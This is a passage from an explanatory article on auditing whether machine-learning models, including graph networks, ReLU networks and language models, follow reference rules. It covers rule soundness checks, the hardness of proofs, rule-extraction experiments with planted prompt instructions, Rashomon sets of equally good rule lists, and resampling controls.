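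Simpler sound rules can therefore always replace a sound monotonic rule. Their conditions mention only a node's own properties and whether it has links of certain types. When the network predicts relations, these simpler rules have the form "if R(x, y) and S(x, y), then T(x, y)", with x and y in the same order throughout. Symmetry, "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)", reverses this order, so it can't be sound unless the network predicts R on other grounds.

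Morris and Horrocks trained averaging networks without negative weights on the WordNet data with planted symmetry rules. The networks were 100% accurate on the test, but a search of all 360,448 possible rules of the simple form found an average of 0.4 sound rules per network. In the earlier networks, which summed neighbours' values and were trained on the same kind of data, every planted symmetry rule was sound.

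Some other designs can't represent certain rules. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning*, proved that a network which describes two things separately and then compares the descriptions, as R-GCNs often do, can't learn rules that connect the two by a path, such as the rule that links a person to a language through a birthplace. Morris and colleagues instead used nodes that represent pairs of things, but their networks can only predict a relation between two things that already appear together in some fact. More training data won't add a reference rule that a model lacks for these reasons.

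Soundness checks can also prove that a model has learned something absurd. On LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, Morris and Horrocks found the sound rule "everything is a publication". Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the network learned to predict "publication" for nodes without any. It had no negative weights, so it could not lower that score for other nodes. Another sound rule was that everyone who advises somebody is an associate professor. These networks were 91.5% accurate on the test. On a Freebase benchmark, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions, each of which predicts a relation regardless of the facts.

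### Is soundness too strict?

A graph with hundreds of identical extra neighbours may never occur in practice. If a network follows a rule on every graph it will be given, an auditor might reasonably say that it has learned the rule. The check also gave standard R-GCNs a score of zero on every dataset, because ordinary training leaves a network with both positive and negative weights, and one harmful combination is enough to make a channel unbounded. These scores can't distinguish a network that learned the planted rules well from one that barely learned them.

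Most rules induced from real data have exceptions, too. Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* that many rules from AnyBURL, a leading rule learner for knowledge graphs, are "soft", meaning they give evidence for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rule A from the ten patients is also soft. A perfect model would have to break it for patient 5, so Rule A could not be sound for that model.

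Morris and colleagues worry that a model that is accurate on one test graph but follows no rule reliably may fail when the graph changes, and real graphs change all the time. Real graphs also contain nodes with many neighbours, since a country or a famous person can have thousands of links. Anil and colleagues provide indirect support for this worry. They used AnyBURL to separate possible answers that at least one rule supports from those that no rule supports. They then used NBFNet, a more advanced graph network, to rank the answers within each group, and placed the supported group first. This combination consistently beat NBFNet alone, which suggests to them that NBFNet tends to learn spurious correlations.

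The objection is strongest against unbounded channels. The proof shows that *some* number of added facts will overturn a prediction, but an auditor would want to know the number, because a rule that fails after three extra neighbours is a much more serious gap than one that fails after 3,000. Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. The objection has no force against "everything is a publication", because a rule that is sound on every graph is also sound on realistic ones.

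### Sorting test questions by rule

A less strict test checks only whether a model gets the right answer on real cases that a reference rule could have solved. *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Fink and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test on FB15k, a part of Freebase. Each test question leaves out one end of a fact, as in "who is married to a?", and a model ranks the possible answers.

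They induced rules from the training facts with their own rule learner, RuleN, and kept those with a confidence of at least 50%. Then they labelled each question with the type of the most confident rule that gave the right answer. The table shows how often each system ranked the right answer first. HolE, RESCAL and TransE are embedding models, which represent things and relations as lists of numbers.

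| Rule that solves the question | Share of questions | RuleN | HolE | RESCAL | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: a is married to b, so b is married to a | 7.2% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Equivalence: two relations imply each other | 60% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| One-way: a capital of a country is a city in it | 6.8% | 83.1% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Path of two links | 7.3% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 28.8% | 1.9% |
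| None of these | 18.4% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 15.8% | 2.7% |

RuleN's own rules defined the categories, which partly explains its high scores in the first four rows. The embedding models' scores are more informative, and they show that these models often failed on questions that a simple rule answers.

TransE never ranked the right answer first on a symmetry question. Its top answer to "who is married to a?" was always a itself. TransE gives each thing a position and each relation an arrow, and it predicts a fact when the arrow leads from the first thing to the second. For marriage, the same arrow has to lead from a to b and from b to a, which is possible only if its length is close to zero. An arrow starting at a then ends closest to a itself.

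This fault would not have shown in the usual score, because TransE put the right answer among its top ten on 85.2% of symmetry questions. Liu and colleagues later ran tests that asked whether given facts were true or false. In those tests, TransE had an F1 score of 98.8% on planted symmetry rules in WordNet, but 56.2% on those in Freebase.

Sorting test questions by rule works only if the test set doesn't systematically exclude the answers a rule predicts. A harder dataset, FB15k-237, leaves out every test fact whose two entities are already directly linked in the training data. Meilicke and colleagues give the example "who murdered John?". The training data may include people killed by a spouse or a brother, but the right answer in the test can never be anyone directly linked to John, so a model that learned the pattern correctly loses points for it. When Meilicke and colleagues removed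 all rules based on direct links from another rule learner, AMIE, its top-ten score rose by about two percentage points.

### The cost of a proof for ordinary networks

For a graph network that adds up its neighbours' values and has no negative weights, the tiny datasets are always the hardest cases, so checking a rule on them is enough to tell whether it holds on every input. Ordinary networks usually have no such worst case. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative totals and leave positive totals unchanged. The result applies to rules like "if age > 60 and smoker, then high" and to *m*-of-*n* rules.

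A false rule can be disproved with a single input that breaks it, because anyone can run the network on that input and see the rule fail. A true rule has no such input, and in the worst case a checker may have to rule out an astronomical number of possibilities. Problems whose false cases have short, easily checked disproofs form the class co-NP. "Complete" means that the problem is in co-NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class (co-NP-hard). Unless P = NP, no method can check every such rule on every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

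Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. The network takes a number between 0 and 1 for each letter and outputs 1 if the numbers encode a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always below 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would also determine quickly whether a puzzle has a solution, even though a puzzle with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ possible choices.

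A second theorem shows that a finite set of such rules can fix the exact numerical output of a ReLU network for every input only if the network gives the same output everywhere. Otherwise the output changes within some small region, and one can alter the network slightly there without breaking any rule. The theorem concerns exact values, such as a risk score of 0.83. A finite set of rules can still determine whether the score is above a threshold, which is all a conclusion like "approve" requires, though the set may be huge.

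### Proof attempts with Prophecy

Hard problems often have easy instances, and Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for rules it has a chance of proving. Prophecy works in four steps:

1. It runs a network on many inputs and records the activations in a late layer.
2. It trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from those activations. Each branch on which all training cases have the same output becomes a rule.
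3. It measures how well the rules hold on separate data.
4. For each output, it takes the rule that covers the most training cases and asks a solver called Marabou to search for a counterexample.

To prove a rule that concludes "the network reads this digit as 5", Marabou checks, for each of the other nine digits, whether the network gives that digit a higher score than it gives 5 on some allowed input. If no such input exists for any of the nine, the rule is proved for the allowed inputs.

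Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network for the MNIST digits. Their rule for 5 had twelve conditions and covered 4,332 training images, and Prophecy proved it in 15 seconds. The rule for 2 covered 917 images. After 20 minutes, Prophecy had proved that no digit from 4 to 9 could outscore 2 on any input satisfying the rule, but the solver had run out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

Even the full proof doesn't cover every possible image, because Prophecy searches only a box around the training images that satisfy the rule. The sides of the box are the lowest and highest values of each pixel and activation across those images. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the box. It first fixes the activations at the values from a single image, and if that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one image, whose output is already known. An auditor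 therefore has to check how large the box was when the proof succeeded.

Prophecy's conditions refer to activations, so they aren't directly comparable with a reference rule about guarantors or smokers, but they can help prove such a rule. To show that "guarantor" leads to "approve", one can prove that every applicant with a guarantor produces a certain pattern of activations, and then that this pattern always leads to approval. Each proof involves only part of the network, which can greatly reduce the computation needed.

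Gopinath and colleagues also applied the first three steps to CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions, to find rules that predict when it correctly tells cars from trucks. They had 263,168 activations for each of 497 images. One rule for correct answers held for every training image it covered, but for only 67.0% of the held-out images it covered. The reported figures imply that CLIP was correct on 100 of the 149 held-out images, or 67.1%, so the rule did no better than picking images at random.

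## Why a reported gap can be false, and a real one missed

Suppose the rules learned from a bank's records include the guarantor rule, and the rules extracted from its model do not. An investigator who concludes that the model failed to learn the rule is relying on three premises:

- *Correctness*: the reference rule is right.
- *Detection*: if the model followed the rule, the extracted rules would include it.
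- *Absence*: the extracted rules do not include it.

Detection and absence together imply that the model does not follow the rule. This is a failure only if the rule is correct, since a model is no worse for ignoring a bad rule. Pisano and colleagues combine correctness and detection in one condition, "assuming the soundness of the induction process", an assumption they do not test. Even absence depends on how strictly the investigator matches rules and how much of a long list they read.

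### Planted behaviours in language models

Detection is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows which rules it follows. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) therefore planted rules in five language models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to recover them from the models' answers.

Each model explained thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality, such as microalgae that absorb carbon dioxide. It also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, positive and controversial it is. These ratings were the inputs for rule extraction. The outputs were measurements of the explanation, such as its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and three ratings from a language model judge.

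To plant a rule, a program added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

- If commonality is 4 or lower, explain the topic in one sentence. Otherwise write several paragraphs.
- If commonality is 2 or lower and positivity is 3 or higher, write several paragraphs. If positivity is 4 or higher, also describe the topic in a subjective, negative way.
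- Do the same as in the previous set, but also use convoluted language if the topic's rating for spanning several fields is 1, 3 or 5.

Each model has 14 planted rules, counting a condition once for every output it affects. Three come from the one-condition set, five from the two-condition set and six from the set with the 1, 3 or 5 condition.

Sovrano compared a decision tree with RuleFit and a new method, RuleSHAP. RuleFit grows many small trees, treats each path as a candidate rule, and gives most candidates a weight of zero. RuleSHAP extends RuleFit by using SHAP scores to make high-scoring properties more likely to enter the trees and to penalize rules built on low-scoring ones.

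Under the strictest measure, a planted rule is recovered only if the top-ranked extracted rule has exactly the same conditions and affects the same output. The table shows how many of the 14 rules each method recovered.

| Model | Topics | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,179 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6,858 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8,846 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
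| Llama-3.1 8B | 10,544 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,178 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

RuleFit recovered 22 of the 70 planted rules (31%) and RuleSHAP recovered 40 (57%). The decision trees recovered none, although they produced more than 4,700 rules. SHAP alone doesn't produce rules, but its top-ranked property was part of the planted condition about 42% of the time for the GPT models and 33% for the Llama models.

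An investigator who relied on RuleFit and exact matching would have reported 48 of the 70 planted rules as missing. Some of those rules may really have been missing, because a language model can ignore an instruction. Sovrano measured how strongly commonality and length were related, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but 0.15 for Llama-3.1 8B, which may have followed the length instruction only loosely.

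Most of the misses were near misses, though. The extracted rule had the right output or the right direction of effect but a different condition or threshold, so exact matching counted it as missing. Sovrano therefore also measured whether the top-ranked rule picked out the same topics as the planted one, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The median was 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP, so by this measure both methods do fairly well and are almost equal.

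The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect. The planted conditions used the same 11 ratings that the extraction methods received, so the right conditions were always available to them. In a real audit, the model may depend on something no one has measured.

### How extraction loses a rule

Low fidelity is the simplest cause of a false gap. The extracted rules could omit a rule that the model follows if that rule alone decides no more cases than the number on which they disagree with the model. The bank's guarantor rule alone decides 3% of applications, so the extracted rules could omit it and still have 97% fidelity to a model that follows it perfectly. Only a fidelity above 97% would exclude this.

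Extraction methods differ greatly in how much they leave out. *CORTEX* (2025) compares several of them on eight datasets. On the mushroom dataset, REFNE's rules covered none of the cases, while TREPAN's covered all of them. On the abalone dataset, the average number of rules ranged from about 7 for one method to about 3,500 for another. The list of "missing" rules would therefore depend mostly on the investigator's choice of method.

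A narrow rule language can produce a false gap even when both runs use the same language. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an income above £30,000, and a network has learned to approve anyone for whom

income + 0.1 × savings > £31,000

The network and the income rule agree exactly for applicants with £10,000 in savings and closely for most others. But a rule learner that can use only one feature per condition has to approximate the network's sloping boundary in steps, such as "income above £31,000" and "income above £29,000 and savings above £20,000". The income rule then appears to be missing from the extracted rules, although the network's decisions match it for nearly everyone.

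Sovrano's condition "1, 3 or 5" causes similar trouble. A pair of thresholds describes a single range, so a learner needs several rules to describe values with gaps between them. RuleFit recovered 27% of the planted rules in the group that included this condition, compared with 40% of the single-condition rules. RuleSHAP recovered 40% and 67%, respectively. The first group also includes at least one ordinary two-condition rule, so these results probably overstate how well the methods handle gaps.

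A rule can be common enough to learn in one sample and too rare in another. Suppose the bank has 10,000 labelled records, but the investigator sends the model only 1,000 applicants because each query costs money. About 300 people in the records qualify only because of a guarantor, compared with about 30 in the smaller sample. A learner that requires 50 cases per rule would find the guarantor rule in the records but not in the model's outputs, even if the model always applied it. Running both inductions on the same cases avoids this error. Sovrano suspects a similar effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the fewest topics and the lowest recovery with RuleSHAP.

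An investigator can test whether the extraction method is able to find a rule by using the reference rules in place of the black box. They label every case with the answer the reference rules give, run the extraction on those labels, and check which rules it recovers. If it misses the guarantor rule even though the labels certainly follow it, the rule's absence from the real extraction is not evidence that the black box failed to learn it. Passing this test is less conclusive than failing it, because a set of rules has sharp boundaries and is probably easier to extract than a network.

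### Matching decisions, different features

High fidelity does not guarantee that the extracted rules use the same conditions as the model. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, examined this on 30 datasets, using random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as black boxes. They learned rules once from the original labels and once from each model's decisions.

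They used Cohen's kappa (κ) to measure how well each rule set matched the model's decisions, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the features in each extracted rule and the features that a standard importance score ranked highest for the model. The table gives averages for one of their rule learners, with κ measured on held-out cases.

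| Black box | Rules from labels (κ) | Rules from outputs (κ) | Feature overlap, rules from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

On the training data, the extracted rules matched the models' decisions almost perfectly, with κ between 0.99 and 1, but used few of the models' key features. When Kozielski and colleagues made the rule learner consider features in order of their importance to the models, the overlap in key features rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. The rules then matched the models' decisions slightly less well if each case had its own order, and clearly less well if one order applied to all cases.

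A low overlap does not prove that a rule is wrong, because importance scores are imperfect and a feature that matters overall need not matter for a particular case. But it does show how a comparison could fail in either direction. An extracted rule that uses a correlated feature, such as the bank's second signature, can suggest a gap when there is none. If the model instead responds to the signature and the extracted rule mentions the guarantor, the two rule sets will match and a real gap will stay hidden.

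Before interpreting any discrepancy, an investigator can also compare the two κ values to check whether the extracted rules predict the model's decisions on new cases better than the reference rules do. For support vector machines, the extracted rules were clearly better. For random forests and boosted trees, the reference rules, which were learned from the labels, predicted the model's decisions about as well. In such cases there is no more reason to treat the extracted rules as a description of the model than the reference rules, and differences between the two sets reveal little about it.

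### Equally good rule sets

The correctness premise can mean only that a rule has high confidence, which anyone can check by counting. To call the rule's absence a failure, the investigator must also assume that a good model would need it. That assumption may be false, because the data often permit several different rule sets of the same quality.

Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. They ran the same learner with the same settings on two different splits of the data. In simplified notation, where "score factor" is a yes-or-no feature of the data, the first split gave:

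```
IF score_factor = yes AND age <= 45 THEN reoffend
IF score_factor = yes AND age > 45 AND misdemeanor = no
   AND priors >= 4 AND sex = male THEN reoffend
```

The other split gave:

```
IF score_factor = yes AND sex = female THEN reoffend
IF score_factor = yes AND age >= 25 AND age <= 45
   AND priors >= 10 AND sex = male THEN reoffend
```

Lawless and colleagues report that the two sets performed almost identically on their own training and test data, yet no rule in one set uses the same combination of features as a rule in the other. The sets also classify some people differently. A man of 30 with the score factor and two prior offences counts as a likely reoffender only under the first set, and a woman of 50 with the score factor does so only under the second. If one set had come from labels and the other from a model's outputs, an investigator would have reported two missing rules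 and two added ones. But both sets came from labels, so the differences cannot show what a model failed to learn. Lawless and colleagues describe making rule sets robust to such changes in the data as an open problem.

Different learners can also produce rule sets of different sizes from the same data. On credit data from FICO, the method of Lawless and colleagues was 71.7% accurate with an average of 13 rules and conditions combined, while RIPPER was 71.8% accurate with 88. A model could therefore lack most of RIPPER's conditions and still predict about as well.

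Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, set out to find every good rule list instead of just one. In a rule list, the first rule that applies to a person gives the answer. Statisticians call the set of all models whose error is within a chosen distance of the best model's a "Rashomon set", after Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect", which describes models of similar accuracy giving different explanations of the same data.

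Mata and colleagues limited the lists to three rules, including the default, and allowed 64 possible conditions. Their program searches through the lists and abandons a partial list once no completion could bring its error within the limit. On COMPAS, it took about 1,000 seconds to find 23,354 rule lists with errors within 15 percentage points of the best. Many of these are poor, because predicting "no" for everyone is only about 10 points worse than the best list.

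Switching from the best list to one within a percentage point of its accuracy changed as many as 11% of the predictions, and for 29% of people, at least one of these lists disagreed with the best one. Two other lists, with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%, disagreed on 32.5% of cases. One used earlier felonies and misdemeanours as a juvenile and having more than three prior offences. The other used sex, any juvenile crimes, and being aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. A model that behaved like one of these lists would seem to have missed every rule in the other if the two were compared.

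COMPAS is an extreme case because reoffending is hard to predict. Two models with error rates *a* and *b* can disagree on at most *a* + *b* of cases. That limit is above two-thirds for two rule lists that are each wrong more than a third of the time, but only 2% for two models with 1% error. Even at 1% error, correlated features may allow the rules to be worded very differently.

Some data do have a single obvious answer. One dataset that Lawless and colleagues used contains final positions in tic-tac-toe, where a player wins with three marks in a row. There are eight possible lines, so a complete description needs eight rules with three conditions each. Their learner was 100% accurate in every test split, and its rules and conditions always added up to 32, which matches eight rules plus 24 conditions. For data like these, a missing rule is much better evidence of a gap.

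### A control from resampled data

An investigator can find out how much the reference rules vary by learning them several times. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) measures the stability of explanations this way. It draws ten random resamples, each as large as the original data but with some cases repeated and others left out. It then learns an interpretable model from each resample and calculates how much the two models in each of the 45 possible pairs differ.

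The same procedure provides a control for comparing reference rules with extracted rules:

1. Draw ten resamples of the labelled cases.
2. For each resample, learn one rule set from the true labels and another from the model's outputs.
3. Calculate the similarity between every pair of reference sets.
4. Calculate the similarity between reference sets and extracted sets that come from different resamples.
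5. Count a discrepancy as evidence about the model only if the similarity in step 4 is clearly lower than in step 3.

Step 4 uses different resamples because two rule sets learned from the same cases share that sample's peculiarities. If the extracted rules and the reference shared a sample, the extracted rules would look closer to the reference than another reference set does, which could hide a real gap.

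Suppose the average Dice index is 0.25 between reference sets and 0.22 between reference and extracted sets. In that case, replacing the labels with the model's outputs changes the rules only slightly more than drawing a new sample does, so no missing rule deserves much attention. If the averages were 0.70 and 0.22, the model would be a much more likely cause of the missing rules.

The control also works for single rules. If the guarantor rule appears in nine of the ten reference sets and in none of the extracted sets, it is worth investigating. A rule that appears in four reference sets and two extracted sets is not, because the reference learner usually fails to find it. Two rules should count as the same if they cover nearly the same cases, since thresholds will shift slightly between resamples.

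Ten resamples may be too few to detect small differences. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach*, one of two methods gave more stable models on average for most datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one dataset. The extracted rules may also be more stable than the reference rules, because a model's outputs can contain less noise than the labels. Calculating the similarity between pairs of extracted rule sets would show whether they are.

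A more stable learner makes the comparison more sensitive. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) calls stability the critical requirement for interpretable rules, and the hardest to meet. Its method, SIRUS, grows many randomized trees and keeps a rule only if it appears in more than a chosen share of them. As a result, SIRUS gave nearly identical rules on two halves of the same data in Margot and Luta's tests. But a high threshold may exclude rules that matter for only a few cases, such as the guarantor rule.

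Resampling detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If an extraction method always describes guarantors by their second signature, the same false gap will appear in every resample. Resampling also cannot recover a condition that the rule language is unable to express. The test that treats the reference rules as the black box is better suited to such errors, so the two controls complement each other.

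### Can a weaker learner check a stronger model?

Pisano and colleagues acknowledge a dilemma that would remain even if the comparison were perfectly stable. A rule learner weaker than the black box cannot detect all of the black box's errors, while one just as strong would make the black box unnecessary. They accept the weaker learner, and say that inducing rules from the raw data is meant to give insight into how well training went, not to provide an optimal solution.

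Because of the dilemma, the comparison cannot list all of the model's errors, but a learner that is weaker overall can still be right where the model is wrong. CN2 found that applicants under 60 do not qualify for Bench-Capon's benefit, a condition that two of three more flexible networks had missed. In the medical experiments by Kodavanti and colleagues, the rules EVOTER learned from the labels were usually less accurate than the network on typical patients, but more accurate on extreme patients in five of nine comparisons.

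To find a model's errors, an investigator needs a rule that is reliable on the cases it covers, and can measure that reliability. Suppose a rule covers 500 labelled cases and is right about 490 of them, and the model contradicts it 60 times. Only ten cases are exceptions to the rule, so at least 50 of the 60 contradictions are errors by the model. This holds even if the rule set as a whole is much less accurate than the model.

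An incomplete set of reference rules can also help choose which cases to inspect. The guarantor rule picks out 50 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom were wrongly rejected. A random sample of 50 would include one or two. Software tests are useful in a similar way, since a test can expose a fault without being able to do the program's job. But finding no mismatch between the rule sets doesn't prove that the model has no gaps, because some conditions are missing from both sets, and extracted rules can be more accurate than the model and so leave out its mistakes.

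The other half of the dilemma, that equal accuracy makes the black box unnecessary, also holds only if a hospital wants a single predictor and gains nothing from a second opinion. Two predictors can be equally accurate and make different errors, as Rule A and the model did on the ten patients. The hospital might then keep both and have a doctor review the patients on whom they disagree.

### Using interpretable models instead

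Some researchers would welcome the conclusion that the black box is unnecessary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building models that people can understand, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) accepts black boxes for low-stakes uses such as online advertising. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and doubts that a black box is ever necessary. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build one that is interpretable.

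This argument applies to comparing rule sets, because anyone who induces reference rules has already made the attempt. The investigator should check how accurate the reference rules are before looking for gaps. If they are as accurate as the model, the bank could use them instead, and nobody would have to work out what the model had missed.

Results from Lawless and colleagues suggest that using an interpretable model instead of a black box is a realistic option for tabular data. They compared random forests with six interpretable methods on 16 datasets. The best interpretable method was more accurate than the forest on six datasets and at most 2.1 percentage points less accurate on the other ten. Choosing the best of six methods after seeing the results somewhat overstates the accuracy of interpretable methods. Support vector machines were also up to 3.4 points more accurate than the best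 interpretable method. A bank or hospital would have to decide whether a gain of that size justifies using a less readable model.

The argument is weaker for images and text. The rules that Nössig and colleagues learned for film reviews were far less accurate than the best black box, and nobody has a readable rule set that could replace a language model. Images and text often lack features that people understand, which also makes it hard to compare rule sets. The comparison therefore works best on data where an interpretable model could most easily replace the black box.

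Following Rudin's proposal also requires being able to choose an interpretable model. A bank designing a new system can do that, but a regulator examining a system the bank already uses cannot. The regulator may still be able to query the model and induce rules from the bank's records. Even imperfect reference rules could then help the regulator decide which decisions to examine, or show the bank that a readable alternative would perform as well.

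Replacing the black box with an interpretable model removes the detection problem, because people can read the rules that are used to make the decisions. Those rules may still be wrong. Both COMPAS rule sets are easy to read, but a court using one would treat some defendants differently from a court using the other. An interpretable pneumonia model could still contain the asthma rule, although a doctor could see it and remove it.
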